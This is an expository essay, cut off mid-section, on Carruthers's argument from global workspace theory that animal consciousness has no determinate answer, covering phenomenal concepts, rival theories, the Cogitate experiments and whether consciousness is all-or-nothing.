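# Carruthers's argument that workspace theory leaves no fact of the matter about consciousness in nonhuman minds

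## What does Carruthers claim?

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher of mind at the University of Maryland, holds that the question of whether nonhuman animals are conscious has no correct answer. He defended this view in a talk, several papers and a book between 2017 and 2020. In his view, a scientist who knew everything about how a monkey's mind works would have nothing left to find out, and would have to decide how to use the word "conscious" before calling the monkey conscious or unconscious.

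Carruthers advises researchers to stop asking which animals are conscious, even though the question is now widely studied. *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness* (Barcellos, 2025) describes the present as a golden age for this research, with specialised journals and welfare laws that rest on claims about which animals are conscious. Carruthers accepts global workspace theory, a leading scientific theory of human consciousness, and works out what follows for minds that differ from ours.

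### Which sense of "conscious"

A mental state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. There is something it is like to taste coffee or have a headache, but not to have your pupils adjust to the light. From here on, "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness.

People also use "conscious" to mean awake. Wakefulness belongs to a whole creature, whereas phenomenal consciousness belongs to particular mental states, and wakefulness plainly comes in degrees. A patient on a hospital trolley is less and less awake as the anaesthetic takes hold. Yet it is still definitely like something to lie there half awake, as Carruthers (2020), in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, points out. (The piece is one of five blog posts that he wrote about his book.)

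Being conscious *of* something just means perceiving it, and perception can go on without any felt experience. Carruthers, in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much* (2005), takes an example from Milner and Goodale, who proposed that humans have two visual systems. When you pick up a cup, the dorsal system steers your hand and fingers, and nothing it produces is conscious. The ventral system gives you the conscious sight of the cup, which you use in deciding what to reach for. Carruthers thinks that even insects perceive. The dispute is about whether there is anything it is like for animals to perceive, not about whether dogs, for example, wake up and see things.

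We each form our idea of consciousness from our own experience. Someone with a headache can attend to it and think "this feeling" without describing the feeling or how the brain produces it. Philosophers call this kind of concept a phenomenal concept. It contains very little, which is important to Carruthers's argument.

### How a global workspace works

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and others later linked it to mechanisms in the brain. A global workspace is a mental architecture in which specialised processes compete and the winning content becomes available to many other systems at once. Carruthers equates the workspace with working memory.

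When you read at the kitchen table while a pan of milk heats behind you, many specialised processes are running, each largely on its own. One turns the marks on the page into words. Others deal with the hum of the fridge, the pressure of the chair and a faint hiss from the stove. Schwitzgebel's *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026) gives a similar example of a process that converts incoming sound into recognisable speech when you hear a language you know.

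The outputs of these processes compete to enter the workspace, and attention strongly influences which of them succeed. Carruthers holds that nothing enters without attention, although some signals are too weak to cross the threshold even with it. At first the words on the page win. Then the hiss grows louder, your attention shifts to it, and it crosses the threshold. In the human brain this crossing is abrupt. Local activity spreads and sustains itself, which researchers call ignition.

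The workspace now broadcasts the hiss to its consumer systems, which use what they receive. The broadcast also travels back to the systems that supplied the input, as the philosopher Jonathan Birch explains in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*. You can now say that the milk is boiling over, decide to get up, work out that you set the heat too high, and remember the mess tomorrow. You can also think about the sound itself and how it struck you. A second earlier, your auditory system was already processing the hiss, but you could do none of this. According to the theory, for the hiss to become conscious is for it to become available in this way.

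In *The Global Workspace*, another of the blog posts, Carruthers also argues that only the nonconceptual part of what the workspace broadcasts makes up what an experience is like. This part is fine-grained perceptual information that no category captures. Edmund Rolls, in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness* (2020), gives the examples of an apple's exact size and exactly how red it is. The rest of the broadcast is conceptual, which means that it sorts things into categories such as *milk* or *boiling over*. When someone welcomes you into her home, the meaning of her words reaches your workspace together with her accent, her timbre and the loudness of her voice. Carruthers thinks the sound makes up the felt experience and the meaning at most influences it.

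### The argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. In adult humans, consciousness is globally broadcast nonconceptual content and nothing more.
2. Consciousness is all-or-nothing. Any mental state either definitely has it or definitely lacks it.
3. The workspaces of other creatures resemble the human workspace by degrees, and in different respects.
4. Nothing in our concept of consciousness says how much resemblance is enough, or which kind.
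5. So there is no fact of the matter about whether creatures with partly similar workspaces are conscious.

Carruthers's argument depends on his denial that qualia exist. He understands qualia as intrinsic felt properties of experience over and above its physical, functional and representational properties. In *The problem of animal consciousness*, Carruthers (2017) concedes that someone who believes in qualia can accept workspace theory as an account of which human states have them. For that person, whether a salmon's states also have qualia is a factual question. On his own view, there is nothing more to the salmon's mind than its organisation, which is like ours in some ways and unlike it in others.

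Carruthers accepts that people have experiences. When a reader of the blog pressed him on this, he replied that qualia are real if the word refers only to whatever prompts philosophers' puzzles about consciousness, because broadcast content prompts them. He rejects only the idea that qualia are something extra, beyond that content. This is also why he thinks it doesn't matter that the question of whether nonhuman minds are conscious can lack an answer. In a short piece for the OUP blog, he writes that we can still ask how far ahead an animal plans, or how closely its working memory resembles ours, and that no further question about qualia remains.

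Birch (2020), in *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness*, treats the thesis as a conditional claim that if workspace theory is both correct and fully reductive, then there are no substantive facts to discover about consciousness in other animals. Someone who rejects either condition need not accept the conclusion. Black (2020), in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy, and the distribution of consciousness*, observes that the same reasoning extends easily to other cognitive theories of consciousness, so a scientist who prefers a rival theory may face the same problem.

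Carruthers claims that consciousness is all-or-nothing, meaning that an experience either definitely occurs or definitely doesn't. Experiences can still differ in richness. If you barely make out a shape in the mist at dusk, the shape is indistinct, but there is definitely something it is like to see it.

Carruthers's 2017 talk lists many ways species can differ. In humans, consumer systems support verbal report, awareness of one's own mental states, long-term memory, sustained emotional reactions and executive function. Executive function includes selecting, rehearsing and inhibiting actions, forming intentions for the future, directing attention, searching memory and modulating emotion. Each of these can vary in its internal complexity and in the sophistication of the concepts it uses. One species might come close to humans in memory but fall far short in inhibition, while the reverse is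 true of another. Carruthers therefore doubts that there is a single scale of similarity to humans on which to rank species.

Carruthers thinks that talk of half-conscious states makes no sense, so he can't accept that an animal whose workspace is half like ours is half conscious. He agrees that we could choose a cutoff and count every creature above it as conscious, but says that the cutoff would be our invention. "This feeling" picks out a state in my own mind and doesn't determine how far another mind may differ before the phrase stops applying. He gives two arguments for this last step. The first is that nothing in our use of phenomenal concepts fixes a boundary. The second is that, when we try to spell out what would make such a concept true of another creature, we end up imagining a different creature.

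Carruthers says that consciousness is all-or-nothing, and that broadcasting is all-or-nothing in adult humans, in whom a content either sets off ignition or doesn't. But he writes in his 2017 slides that "global broadcasting architecture varies by degrees across species". His argument depends on these differences of degree, because if every species either had a workspace or lacked one, we could settle the salmon's case by finding out which.

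Much of the variation Carruthers describes is in the systems that receive the broadcast, called consumer systems. An animal's brain could therefore have a threshold for entry to the workspace as sharp as ours, and there could still be no fact of the matter about whether the animal is conscious. One reader of the blog asked how many consumer systems must receive a broadcast, and whether one would be enough. Carruthers replied that there is no fact of the matter beyond the set of consumer systems that mature humans have.

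Carruthers uses the word "mature" deliberately. Under *The Negative Semantic Argument*, he extends the conclusion to human infants, young children and some adults with brain damage, because workspace theory also applies to them only in degrees. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the argument. Carruthers answers that intuitions about who is conscious should be given no weight here. He notes that they differ widely, with some people attributing consciousness only to humans and others attributing it to plants and even subatomic particles.

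### What the conclusion is not

Carruthers gives no answer to the question of whether salmon are conscious, whereas someone who denies that they are answers no. When Carruthers told his audience in 2017 to stop asking whether animals are conscious, he added that this was "not because they aren't".

Carruthers also rejects agnosticism, the view that the question has an answer which we may never learn. Suppose we knew every function, representation and neuron in the salmon's mind, and exactly where it matched our own. An agnostic would say that we might still be missing a fact about whether the salmon is conscious, but Carruthers says there would be no such fact to miss. On his view, calling the salmon conscious would then give it a new label without adding any information.

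His view is harder to separate from the idea that "conscious" is vague. Barcellos explains the difference by comparing "bald" with "square". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and we can describe them well enough as going bald, but a figure is either square or not. Carruthers thinks consciousness is all-or-nothing, like being square, so he can't call the salmon a borderline case that is somewhat conscious in the way a man can be somewhat bald.

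A reader of *The Positive Semantic Argument*, the last of the blog posts, suggested that the problem was ambiguity in terms like "phenomenal consciousness". Carruthers replied that he did not think the problem was ambiguity or vagueness. He explained that someone who uses a phenomenal concept makes no commitment about the structures or functions that underlie the feeling. He called this "a sort of indeterminacy, perhaps", which is more tentative than his rejection of the other two diagnoses.

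A term can be all-or-nothing in the cases it was made for and have no settled application elsewhere. In ordinary chess, for example, every position either is checkmate or is not. But some variants give each player two kings, and the ordinary rules don't settle whether it is checkmate when only one of them has no escape. The variant's inventor can stipulate an answer, but nobody can discover one by studying the position. Many people will feel that the comparison fails because checkmate is a human convention and pain is not. Carruthers's denial of qualia is meant to remove that feeling, and a reader who still has it has probably not accepted his first premise.

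Carruthers's two ideas may conflict. In a review of *Human and Animal Minds*, Jonathan Simon asks how consciousness can be all-or-nothing in humans if there is no fact of the matter about whether infants, who are human too, are conscious. Simon suggests a narrower reading, on which each state of a determinately conscious being is either determinately conscious or determinately not. That reading would remove the conflict, but Simon is unsure that Carruthers can defend it.

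### How he arrived at it

Carruthers has changed his mind about animals twice. In *Phenomenal Consciousness* (2000) he defended a higher-order theory, which says that a perception becomes conscious when it is available to a faculty that can form thoughts about it. A perception of green then represents both green and the experience of green. Few animals seem able to think about their own mental states, and researchers disputed whether even chimpanzees can. So on this theory few animals besides humans, and perhaps none, are conscious.

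Carruthers's paper on why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much dates from this period. It appeared in a journal in 2004 and in a collection of his essays in 2005. A shopper picks a ripe tomato because she sees that it is red, and a monkey picks a fruit for the same reason. On the higher-order theory, only the shopper's seeing is conscious, but seeing red explains both choices. The paper also discusses Baars's workspace. At that time Carruthers thought that animals might well have globally broadcast states and still lack consciousness, because they had no faculty of higher-order thought to receive those states.

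Carruthers later gave up the higher-order theory for workspace theory. Simon reports that by 2019 Carruthers thought both theories could meet his conditions for an adequate account, and chose workspace theory because it was simpler. Carruthers recalls in *Reducing the Phenomenal* that he once held a view closer to the philosopher Michael Tye's, that consciousness is very widespread among animals. He had reached his present position by November 2017, when he spoke at a workshop on animal consciousness at New York University.

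Two papers followed in 2018, "Comparative psychology without consciousness" and "The problem of animal consciousness". The book, *Human and Animal Minds: The Consciousness Questions Laid to Rest*, came out in 2019, and the blog posts and the article "Stop caring about consciousness" in 2020. Throughout these changes he held that animal consciousness matters little to comparative psychology or to ethics. He first argued for this on the grounds that consciousness does almost nothing to explain the behaviour that humans and animals share, and later on the grounds that there is no extra property to care about.

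Carruthers has since moved on to other subjects. The two entries dated after 2020 in *Articles on animals*, his own list of papers, are about metacognition (2022) and curiosity (2024), not animal consciousness. His latest book, *Explaining Actions*, is about how people ordinarily explain what others do by their beliefs, desires and intentions, according to the University of Maryland's *New book from Peter* (2025).

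## Why does he identify human consciousness with globally broadcast content?

Carruthers's first premise is that, in adult humans, conscious experience and globally broadcast nonconceptual content always occur together and are the same thing. Experiments can support the claim that they occur together, but can't by themselves establish that they are identical because, as he concedes, someone who believes in qualia can accept the same results. He defends the identity claim with an argument about how we think about our own experiences.

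### Four conditions on a theory

In *Human and Animal Minds*, Carruthers sets conditions that any theory of consciousness has to meet. Simon counts four of them.

Experience is more fine-grained than our concepts. If you hold two white paint cards side by side, you may see that one is slightly warmer, though you have no concept for either shade beyond "this one" and "that one". A theory of consciousness has to leave room for such detail. It also has to allow for widespread unconscious perception, in the ventral visual system as well as the dorsal one, so it can't count everything the ventral system produces as conscious. Carruthers also requires that consciousness be all-or-nothing, at least in adult humans, and he thinks workspace theory meets this condition because ignition has a sharp threshold.

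The remaining condition concerns the "hard problem", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of why physical processing in the brain comes with any experience at all. Philosophers illustrate the problem with thought experiments, such as imagining a creature physically just like you that feels nothing. Carruthers requires that conscious states be of a kind that can prompt such thoughts in whoever has them. You must be able to think, of a state you are in, that your brain could have been exactly as it is while *this* was different. He argues that we need some way to specify what a theory of consciousness is about, and that it is about whatever we imagine that creature lacking. Simon agrees with him on that.

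Carruthers then runs the main rivals through the conditions, with these results.

| Theory | What makes a state conscious | Conditions it fails, according to Carruthers |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory (Giulio Tononi) | It belongs to a network that strongly influences itself as a whole | All-or-nothing, unconscious perception, hard-problem thoughts |
| Brainstem integration theory (Bjorn Merker) | The brainstem integrates it, with no need of the cortex | All-or-nothing, unconscious perception, hard-problem thoughts |
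| Fragile short-term memory theory (Ned Block) | It is in a brief store that holds more than working memory can | All-or-nothing, unconscious perception, hard-problem thoughts |
| Actual higher-order thought theory (David Rosenthal) | The person is having a thought about it | Fineness of grain |
| Dual content theory (Carruthers's earlier view) | It is available to higher-order thought, which gives it a second content | None |
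| Global workspace theory | The workspace broadcasts it | None |

Rosenthal's theory would make experience coarser than it is. On his theory, a thought about an experience settles what the experience is like, but thoughts are made of concepts, and nobody has enough concepts to match every shade they can tell apart. A network can have more or less integrated information, so it is hard to see why consciousness would not come in degrees too. But a defender of integrated information theory could reply that consciousness does come in degrees, and then Carruthers's objection is only as strong as the condition that consciousness is all-or-nothing.

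Carruthers takes Block's theory to be the most plausible competitor to workspace theory. If a dozen letters flash on a screen and vanish before a cue tells you which row to report, you can report whichever row it picks, though you could never have reported all twelve letters. Block infers that you consciously saw more than working memory could hold. In *The Global Workspace*, Carruthers answers that you consciously saw the gist of the display and a few of the letters. The other letters were held unconsciously in the fragile store until the cue directed your attention to some of them. He says the brain extracts gist quickly and without focal attention. Since he also holds that broadcasting requires attention, he presumably has to say that attention spread thinly over the whole scene is enough for the gist to be broadcast.

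Both accounts fit what people report, so Carruthers needs another reason to prefer his own. The hard-problem condition seems to give him one, because you can't puzzle over a letter that never reached the systems you use to puzzle. Simon accepts that we identify consciousness through such puzzles, but he doesn't think it follows that the underlying state must be broadcast. For all we know, he says, our first-person concepts pick out a looping process in Block's fragile store.

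Carruthers's earlier theory, which he defended in *Explaining the phenomena* (2001), meets all four conditions. It holds that perceptions gain a second content by being available to higher-order thought. Workspace theory also makes perceptions available in this way, but doesn't claim that they gain a second content. Carruthers once believed that workspace theory failed one of the conditions. When he changed his mind, only simplicity was left to decide between the two theories. The choice matters for animals because the older theory gave a definite answer for most of them, while workspace theory, as he reads it, gives none.

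### Same stimulus, different experience

The evidence that Carruthers finds most elegant comes from experiments in which the stimulus stays the same while awareness of it changes. In backward masking, a faint word or shape appears for a fraction of a second and another image follows at once. People often miss the first image, though they would have seen it on its own. In the attentional blink, people watch a rapid series of images for two targets. Noticing the first target ties up their attention, so they often miss the second if it comes soon after. Researchers can adjust the brightness and duration so that people see the stimulus on about half the trials. They then compare brain activity on those trials with activity on the trials when people missed the same stimulus. In both kinds of experiment, Carruthers reports, brain activity stays local when people miss the stimulus and becomes global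 when they see it.

In binocular rivalry experiments, researchers show one eye a face, say, and the other a house, and neither image is faint or brief. Most of the time the viewer sees one image and then the other, switching every few seconds, though the images don't change. Researchers can track when the switch happens and see how the brain's processing of the face changes as it enters or leaves awareness. They find the same contrast between global and local activity.

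Carruthers gives two reasons to think that the extra activity, much of it in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, is related to seeing the stimulus and not just to preparing to report it. In some experiments people must guess the orientation of a line whether they saw it or not, so they make the same response either way, and the difference in brain activity remains. It also remains when people simply watch without responding.

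These experiments also rule out the simpler theory that nonconceptual content is conscious wherever it occurs. The brain represents the masked shape and the suppressed face in fine detail too, but, as Carruthers points out in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, these are standard examples of unconscious perception. So his account also requires the content to be globally broadcast.

Carruthers has more trouble defending the exclusion of concepts. Rolls, in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness*, gives the example of doubling numbers in his head, being told that he has made a mistake, and going back over the steps to find it. Numbers are clearly conceptual, and Rolls says that they are plainly part of his experience. Carruthers would say that the feeling comes from the imagery that goes with the sums, such as the sound of the digits in inner speech. It is hard to see how introspection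 could settle this. But the dispute makes little difference to the argument about animals, and Carruthers calls it somewhat orthogonal to the book's main thesis.

### Signal strength and performance

The philosopher Matthias Michel (2021), reviewing the book for *Philosophical Review*, thinks that Carruthers deals successfully with the worry about reporting but overlooks a more serious one. To make a stimulus invisible, experimenters usually weaken the signal it produces in the brain until people can barely tell one stimulus from another. They don't weaken it in the same way in the conscious condition, so the two conditions differ in signal strength and in how much people can do with the signal, as well as in awareness. The global activity might reflect the stronger signal or the better performance rather than awareness.

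Showing the same picture each time doesn't remove this problem, because the brain's response to an identical flash varies from moment to moment, and people are likely to notice the flash when the response is strong. To separate awareness from performance, researchers need conditions in which people do equally well at telling stimuli apart but differ in whether they consciously see them. Michel says nearly all the experiments cited for workspace theory lack this control. He mentions exceptions, including Persaud and colleagues (2011), who studied blindsight, a condition in which brain damage leaves people able to respond to things they say they can't see. Persaud's team found prefrontal and parietal activity related to awareness that better performance did not fully explain.

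Carruthers could reply that a strong signal is what gets a content into the workspace, so we should expect strong signals and broadcasting to occur together. But we would also expect this if a strong signal in the visual system were enough for consciousness and broadcasting were one of its effects. The standard experiments fit both possibilities, so they favour workspace theory less than Carruthers suggests.

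### The Cogitate test

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) reports the Cogitate Consortium's test of the two theories against each other. In this adversarial collaboration, supporters of both theories agreed beforehand on what each theory predicted and which results would count against it. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data. The paper's authors include Stanislas Dehaene and Giulio Tononi, leading proponents of workspace theory and integrated information theory respectively.

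The 256 participants all did the same task. The researchers measured brain activity with functional MRI in 120 of them and with magnetoencephalography, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields, in 102. The other 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each category had 20 examples, which appeared facing left, right or forward, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block participants watched for two particular targets, such as one face and one object, so the researchers could look separately at pictures that had nothing to do with the task. The researchers used a third of the data to refine their methods and kept the rest for the test.

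Supporters of workspace theory predicted that activity in the prefrontal cortex would show what a person was seeing. They expected a burst of ignition there 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared and another after it vanished, when the workspace updates again. Between the bursts, the workspace would hold the content without detectable activity. They also expected brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and the visual areas that respond to faces or objects. Supporters of integrated information theory instead expected activity and synchrony at the back of the brain, lasting as long as the experience.

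Workspace theory did best on categories. A computer could tell whether someone was looking at a face or an object about 70% of the time from prefrontal electrodes, and over 95% of the time from electrodes at the back of the brain. Guessing would give 50%. The computer could also tell which way a face was pointing with about 95% accuracy from the back of the brain, but not from the prefrontal electrodes, where statistical tests favoured the absence of this information by a factor of between five and nine. The prefrontal electrodes also carried no information about which particular face or object the person was looking at.

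The burst predicted for when a picture disappeared was missing too. More than 120 of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but in the main analysis none showed the predicted pair of bursts. An exploratory search found one that did, but earlier than predicted. The synchrony measure that the teams had agreed on beforehand supported neither theory, though another measure showed the expected link between the prefrontal cortex and the visual areas. Integrated information theory also failed a prediction, because the sustained synchrony it expected at the back of the brain did not appear.

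*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that insensitive instruments don't explain the missing burst, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared and other parts of the brain responded when the pictures vanished. Supporters of workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data, and Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have set out a protocol for testing both theories in monkeys and mice.

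Carruthers can accommodate some of these findings. Every picture in the experiment was clearly visible, so the results don't bear on the contrast he relies on between seen and unseen stimuli. He also identifies consciousness with what the workspace does, which some other network might do if the prefrontal cortex turned out not to. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists can respond in this way.

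The results about orientation and identity are more awkward for him than for other workspace theorists. "Face" is the sort of category that he excludes from what experience is like. The angle of a face and the look of one particular face are closer to the perceptual detail that he says experience consists of, but the researchers couldn't find that information in the prefrontal cortex. Timing is also a problem, because information about category lasted only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds in the prefrontal electrodes, even when the picture stayed up for 1.5 seconds. Other workspace theorists can say that each update supports an experience that lasts until the next one. If experience is identical to broadcast content, Carruthers has to explain in what sense the workspace is still broadcasting a face that it is holding silently.

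### From correlation to identity

Carruthers admits in *The Global Workspace* that even if better experiments removed all these doubts and showed that broadcasting and consciousness match perfectly, the evidence would still concern only what accompanies consciousness. He thinks that people who already have good reasons to reject nonphysical qualia may identify consciousness with broadcast content by default. But he also offers a positive reason to do so, which is that workspace theory can explain why consciousness seems to be something more than broadcast content. Black quotes a 2018 passage in which Carruthers calls this the key reason for thinking that the two are identical.

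The appeal of a few famous thought experiments needs explaining. A philosophical zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no experience, and most people find that they can imagine one. Frank Jackson's Mary is a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she comes out and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Even a full description of what happens in the brain seems to leave out why any of it should feel like this, which philosophers call the explanatory gap. People who believe in qualia say we have all these reactions because experience has a property that physical descriptions omit.

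Carruthers's alternative is the phenomenal-concept strategy, which traces the reactions to the concepts we use. A phenomenal concept such as "this feeling" is isolated from our concepts of brains and functions. You cannot deduce from the concept "globally broadcast content" that such content is *this*, or from the concept "this feeling" that the feeling is globally broadcast. Similarly, you could know the date and time of every event in the history of the universe and be unable to work out from that what time it is now. Few people conclude that the present moment has a special property missing from that history.

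If phenomenal concepts are isolated in this way, we should expect the thought experiments to work on us even if there are no qualia. I can describe my duplicate's brain as fully as I like without contradicting myself when I add "but he lacks *this*". Mary could not think "so this is what it is like to see red" in her room, because she had no experience of red to point to. When she comes out she gains a new thought, but it may be about a brain state she already knew everything about.

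Carruthers used to treat phenomenal concepts as recognitional, like the ability to tell that something is red by looking, and his 2017 slides still describe them that way. He gives this up in *Reducing the Phenomenal* because people can only recognise what they have met before, and Mary has her thought the first time she sees red. He now follows the philosopher Jesse Prinz, who holds that phenomenal concepts point to something with which the thinker is directly acquainted. This acquaintance is nothing mysterious. When someone looking at a paint sample thinks "this is the colour for the living room", "this" can refer to the colour because the workspace has broadcast it to the systems that form judgements. If the same person thinks "this is what it is like to see red", a tacit concept of experience makes "this" refer to the seeing rather than the paint.

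You can directly pick out in thought only what reaches the systems you think with, and according to workspace theory, these are among the systems that receive globally broadcast content. The perception of a masked word doesn't reach them, so nobody has wondered whether a zombie could lack it. Carruthers can therefore use the same theory to explain both which states are conscious and why those states puzzle us.

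One reader of the blog objected by quoting Chalmers, who wrote in 1996 that workspace theory doesn't explain why accessible information should be *experienced*. Carruthers replied that Chalmers assumes what he needs to prove, since the question makes sense only if experience is something over and above accessible information. The reader answered that the two might be identical and the felt character of experience would still need explaining. I can understand Carruthers's account and still want to ask the reader's question, as his account predicts. So the persistence of the question doesn't count against him, but it doesn't show that he is right either.

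### The zombie's zombie

Chalmers has also attacked the strategy directly, by asking whether my zombie twin, who is physically identical to me but not conscious, has phenomenal concepts. If they are by definition concepts of real feelings, he has none, so physical facts can't explain why I have them. If we instead define them by how they work, as isolated concepts that perceptions trigger, he has them too. But Chalmers thinks my twin is wrong when he says "I am conscious", while I am right, so having these concepts can't explain the knowledge that I have and he lacks.

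Carruthers and Veillet (2007), in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, accept the definition based on how the concepts work but deny that the zombie is wrong. They compare him with a speaker in Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. The clear liquid in Twin Earth's rivers is not H₂O but another substance, which people there call "water". When one of them says "water is refreshing", he is right about that liquid. Likewise, the zombie's "this" refers to his own inner states, which do everything mine do but have no feel. What he says about those states is true because he has them.

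When the zombie looks at a tomato, he thinks that there could be someone physically and functionally exactly like him who lacked *this*. Because his concept is isolated, he finds no contradiction in the idea, and so he has imagined a zombie version of himself. He also believes that Mary learns something when she leaves her room, and that no science could explain why his states are like *this*. He has no feelings that could explain these beliefs, but the isolation of his concepts does explain them. Chalmers's concepts work in the same way, and he goes through the same reasoning from beginning to end. If the isolation of these concepts is enough to explain the zombie's thoughts, it should be enough to explain Chalmers's.

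Carruthers and Veillet think it unlikely that the zombie is under an illusion and his "this" refers to nothing, but they say that it wouldn't matter. A child may behave well because he believes that Santa brings presents only to good children. Santa doesn't exist, but we still have to explain the child's reasoning, and his concept of Santa is part of the explanation. Likewise, we would have to explain the zombie's reasoning even if his "this" referred to nothing, and feelings wouldn't help us do so.

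Another reply is that my judgement about my pain is based on the pain itself, while the zombie's judgement has no such basis. Carruthers and Veillet answer that this assumes that something extra exists, which the thought experiments were supposed to prove. That seems a fair answer to an *argument* for qualia, but many people who believe in qualia don't infer them from thought experiments. They think they know about them simply by being in pain. They can accept that a zombie would say all the same things and conclude only that what we say is poor evidence of what we feel.

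Carruthers and Veillet recognise that their argument could support a modest conclusion or an ambitious one. The modest conclusion is that zombies, Mary and the explanatory gap give us no reason to believe in qualia, though qualia might still exist. The ambitious one is that, once we can explain all the puzzling thoughts without qualia, the most reasonable view is that there are none. Carruthers needs the ambitious conclusion, because the modest one leaves open that there is a fact about whether a salmon has qualia.

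In a piece for Oxford University Press's blog, Carruthers writes, "There are no qualia." On his view, when someone sees a rose, there is one state in their head, with one set of physical and functional properties, which they can think of as a perception of red or as "this feel". He suggests that people find this hard to accept because they are born dualists, whose intuitions about minds don't fit their intuitions about physical objects. He thinks the same mismatch explains why people everywhere have been open to belief in ghosts and an afterlife.

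Carruthers argues that there are no qualia because we don't need them to explain anything. This is an ordinary appeal to simplicity, like the one that leads people to disbelieve in ghosts. It is more convincing if one thinks of qualia as something posited to explain our puzzlement than if one thinks we are directly aware of them. He gives a good account of why people would believe they were directly aware of qualia even if they weren't, which weakens that belief but doesn't refute it.

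### Do scientists need to explain the gap?

Black is sympathetic to much of this. He thinks the phenomenal-concept strategy is the best way, and perhaps the only way, to hold both that consciousness is real and that it is physical. But he objects to Carruthers turning it into a test that scientific theories must pass. In practice, Black says, scientists look for the brain processes that go with consciousness and hardly ever try to explain away the explanatory gap. Scientists in other fields conclude that two things are identical because identity best explains the evidence, without having to deduce one from the other. Black sees no reason to ask more of a theory of consciousness. He treats the question of why the identity feels wrong to us as one for psychologists, who will probably answer it one day.

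Black acknowledges a difficulty with relying on correlation. In a human brain, broadcasting and the neural activity that carries it out always occur together, so an experiment that finds one also finds the other. The philosopher David Papineau has argued that, if phenomenal concepts are isolated, nothing could tell us which of the two is consciousness. Black replies that the isolation is not complete, and that introspection tells us something about what consciousness does.

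Even if Black is right that ordinary scientific reasoning is enough, Carruthers and other workspace theorists can still conclude that consciousness is broadcast content, provided the experiments are good enough. But they would then need complete answers to Michel's confound and the Cogitate results, which they don't yet have. The phenomenal-concept strategy can't make up for this, because it doesn't favour workspace theory in particular. In 2007 Carruthers and Veillet noted that several incompatible theories could use it, and Carruthers had already used a version of it to defend the theory he later abandoned.

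So Carruthers has a stronger case against qualia than for identifying consciousness with global broadcasting. A reader could accept that there are no qualia to explain and still doubt that the workspace theory explains consciousness.

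## Is consciousness all-or-nothing?

Carruthers relies twice on the claim that consciousness is all-or-nothing, once as a condition on any theory of consciousness and once as the second premise of his argument about other minds. He bases the claim on introspection, and he thinks that the research on ignition supports it.

### The introspective case

As an anaesthetic takes hold, the voices around you may blur into a mumble, so that you can't make out the words or tell who is speaking. But as long as you hear the mumble, there is definitely something it is like to hear it, just as there is something it is like to see the shape in the mist. Carruthers finds no fainter state that is only partly conscious.

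Carruthers accepts that much does vary by degree in these cases. You are less awake, the sounds are weaker, and you take in less detail. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, points out that you can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles. The number is indefinite, but there is definitely something it is like to picture the hen. Michel makes a similar distinction for intensity. We can easily conceive of being conscious of a dim light, but it is hard to say what being dimly conscious of a light would be. Simon explains that Carruthers's claim is about degrees of truth, meaning that however faint or blurred an experience is, it is completely true that you are having it.

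Michel contrasts "bald", which allows borderline cases, with "triangle", and Barcellos similarly contrasts it with "square". The comparison clarifies Carruthers's claim but gives it little support. Nothing is kind of a triangle, because the definition of a triangle rules that out. We have no such definition of consciousness, and our only reason to think it is all-or-nothing is that we can't imagine an in-between case.

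Carruthers also denies that some conscious states are more conscious than others, and that some states are neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious. Either claim could be true without the other. Schwitzgebel discusses a comparison with money, in which a millionaire has far more than someone with a penny, yet there is a sharp difference between having a penny and having nothing. Consciousness might likewise have degrees and still have a sharp lower limit. The experiences of the mumble and the misty shape don't count against that possibility, because they are definitely conscious but might still be less conscious than a clear view of a face.

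### A threshold in the brain

Carruthers says that a step function underlies broadcasting in adult humans, meaning that a content is broadcast either fully or not at all. A light switch works the same way, since pressing it gently does nothing and pressing it slightly harder turns the light fully on. Carruthers needs broadcasting to be all-or-nothing because he identifies consciousness with what the workspace broadcasts. If a content could be half broadcast, he would have to accept half-conscious states or give up the theory.

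Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, used the attentional blink, in which noticing one target makes people likely to miss the next, to test whether consciousness switches on abruptly. Participants rated the visibility of the second target, a word, on a scale with many intermediate values, but they used the scale in an all-or-none way. They either identified a word shown during the blink just as well as one shown outside it, or did not detect it at all.

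In his lectures, Dehaene (2026) still presents recordings from a 2005 follow-up experiment. Seen and unseen words produced the same early activity in visual areas, in waves at 96 and 180 milliseconds after the word appeared. The responses diverged suddenly at around 270 milliseconds, and in later waves, at 436 and 576 milliseconds, the difference was all-or-none.

Del Cul and colleagues (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, found a similar pattern when they varied the delay between a digit and its mask. At the longest delay, participants rated the digit's visibility above a quarter of the scale on 97.4% of trials, compared with 0.3% when there was no digit. At intermediate delays, the ratings formed two clusters, one at zero and one at maximum visibility, rather than gathering in the middle. The proportion of digits that participants saw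 rose fastest between delays of 33 and 66 milliseconds.

The average response could rise steeply with stimulus strength whether the underlying process is all-or-nothing or graded, because a graded process may be most sensitive near the middle of its range. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, therefore measured how much the response varied across repetitions of the same stimulus. A stimulus near the threshold would trigger an all-or-nothing response in some trials but not others, so responses would vary most there. A graded process would produce an intermediate response each time.

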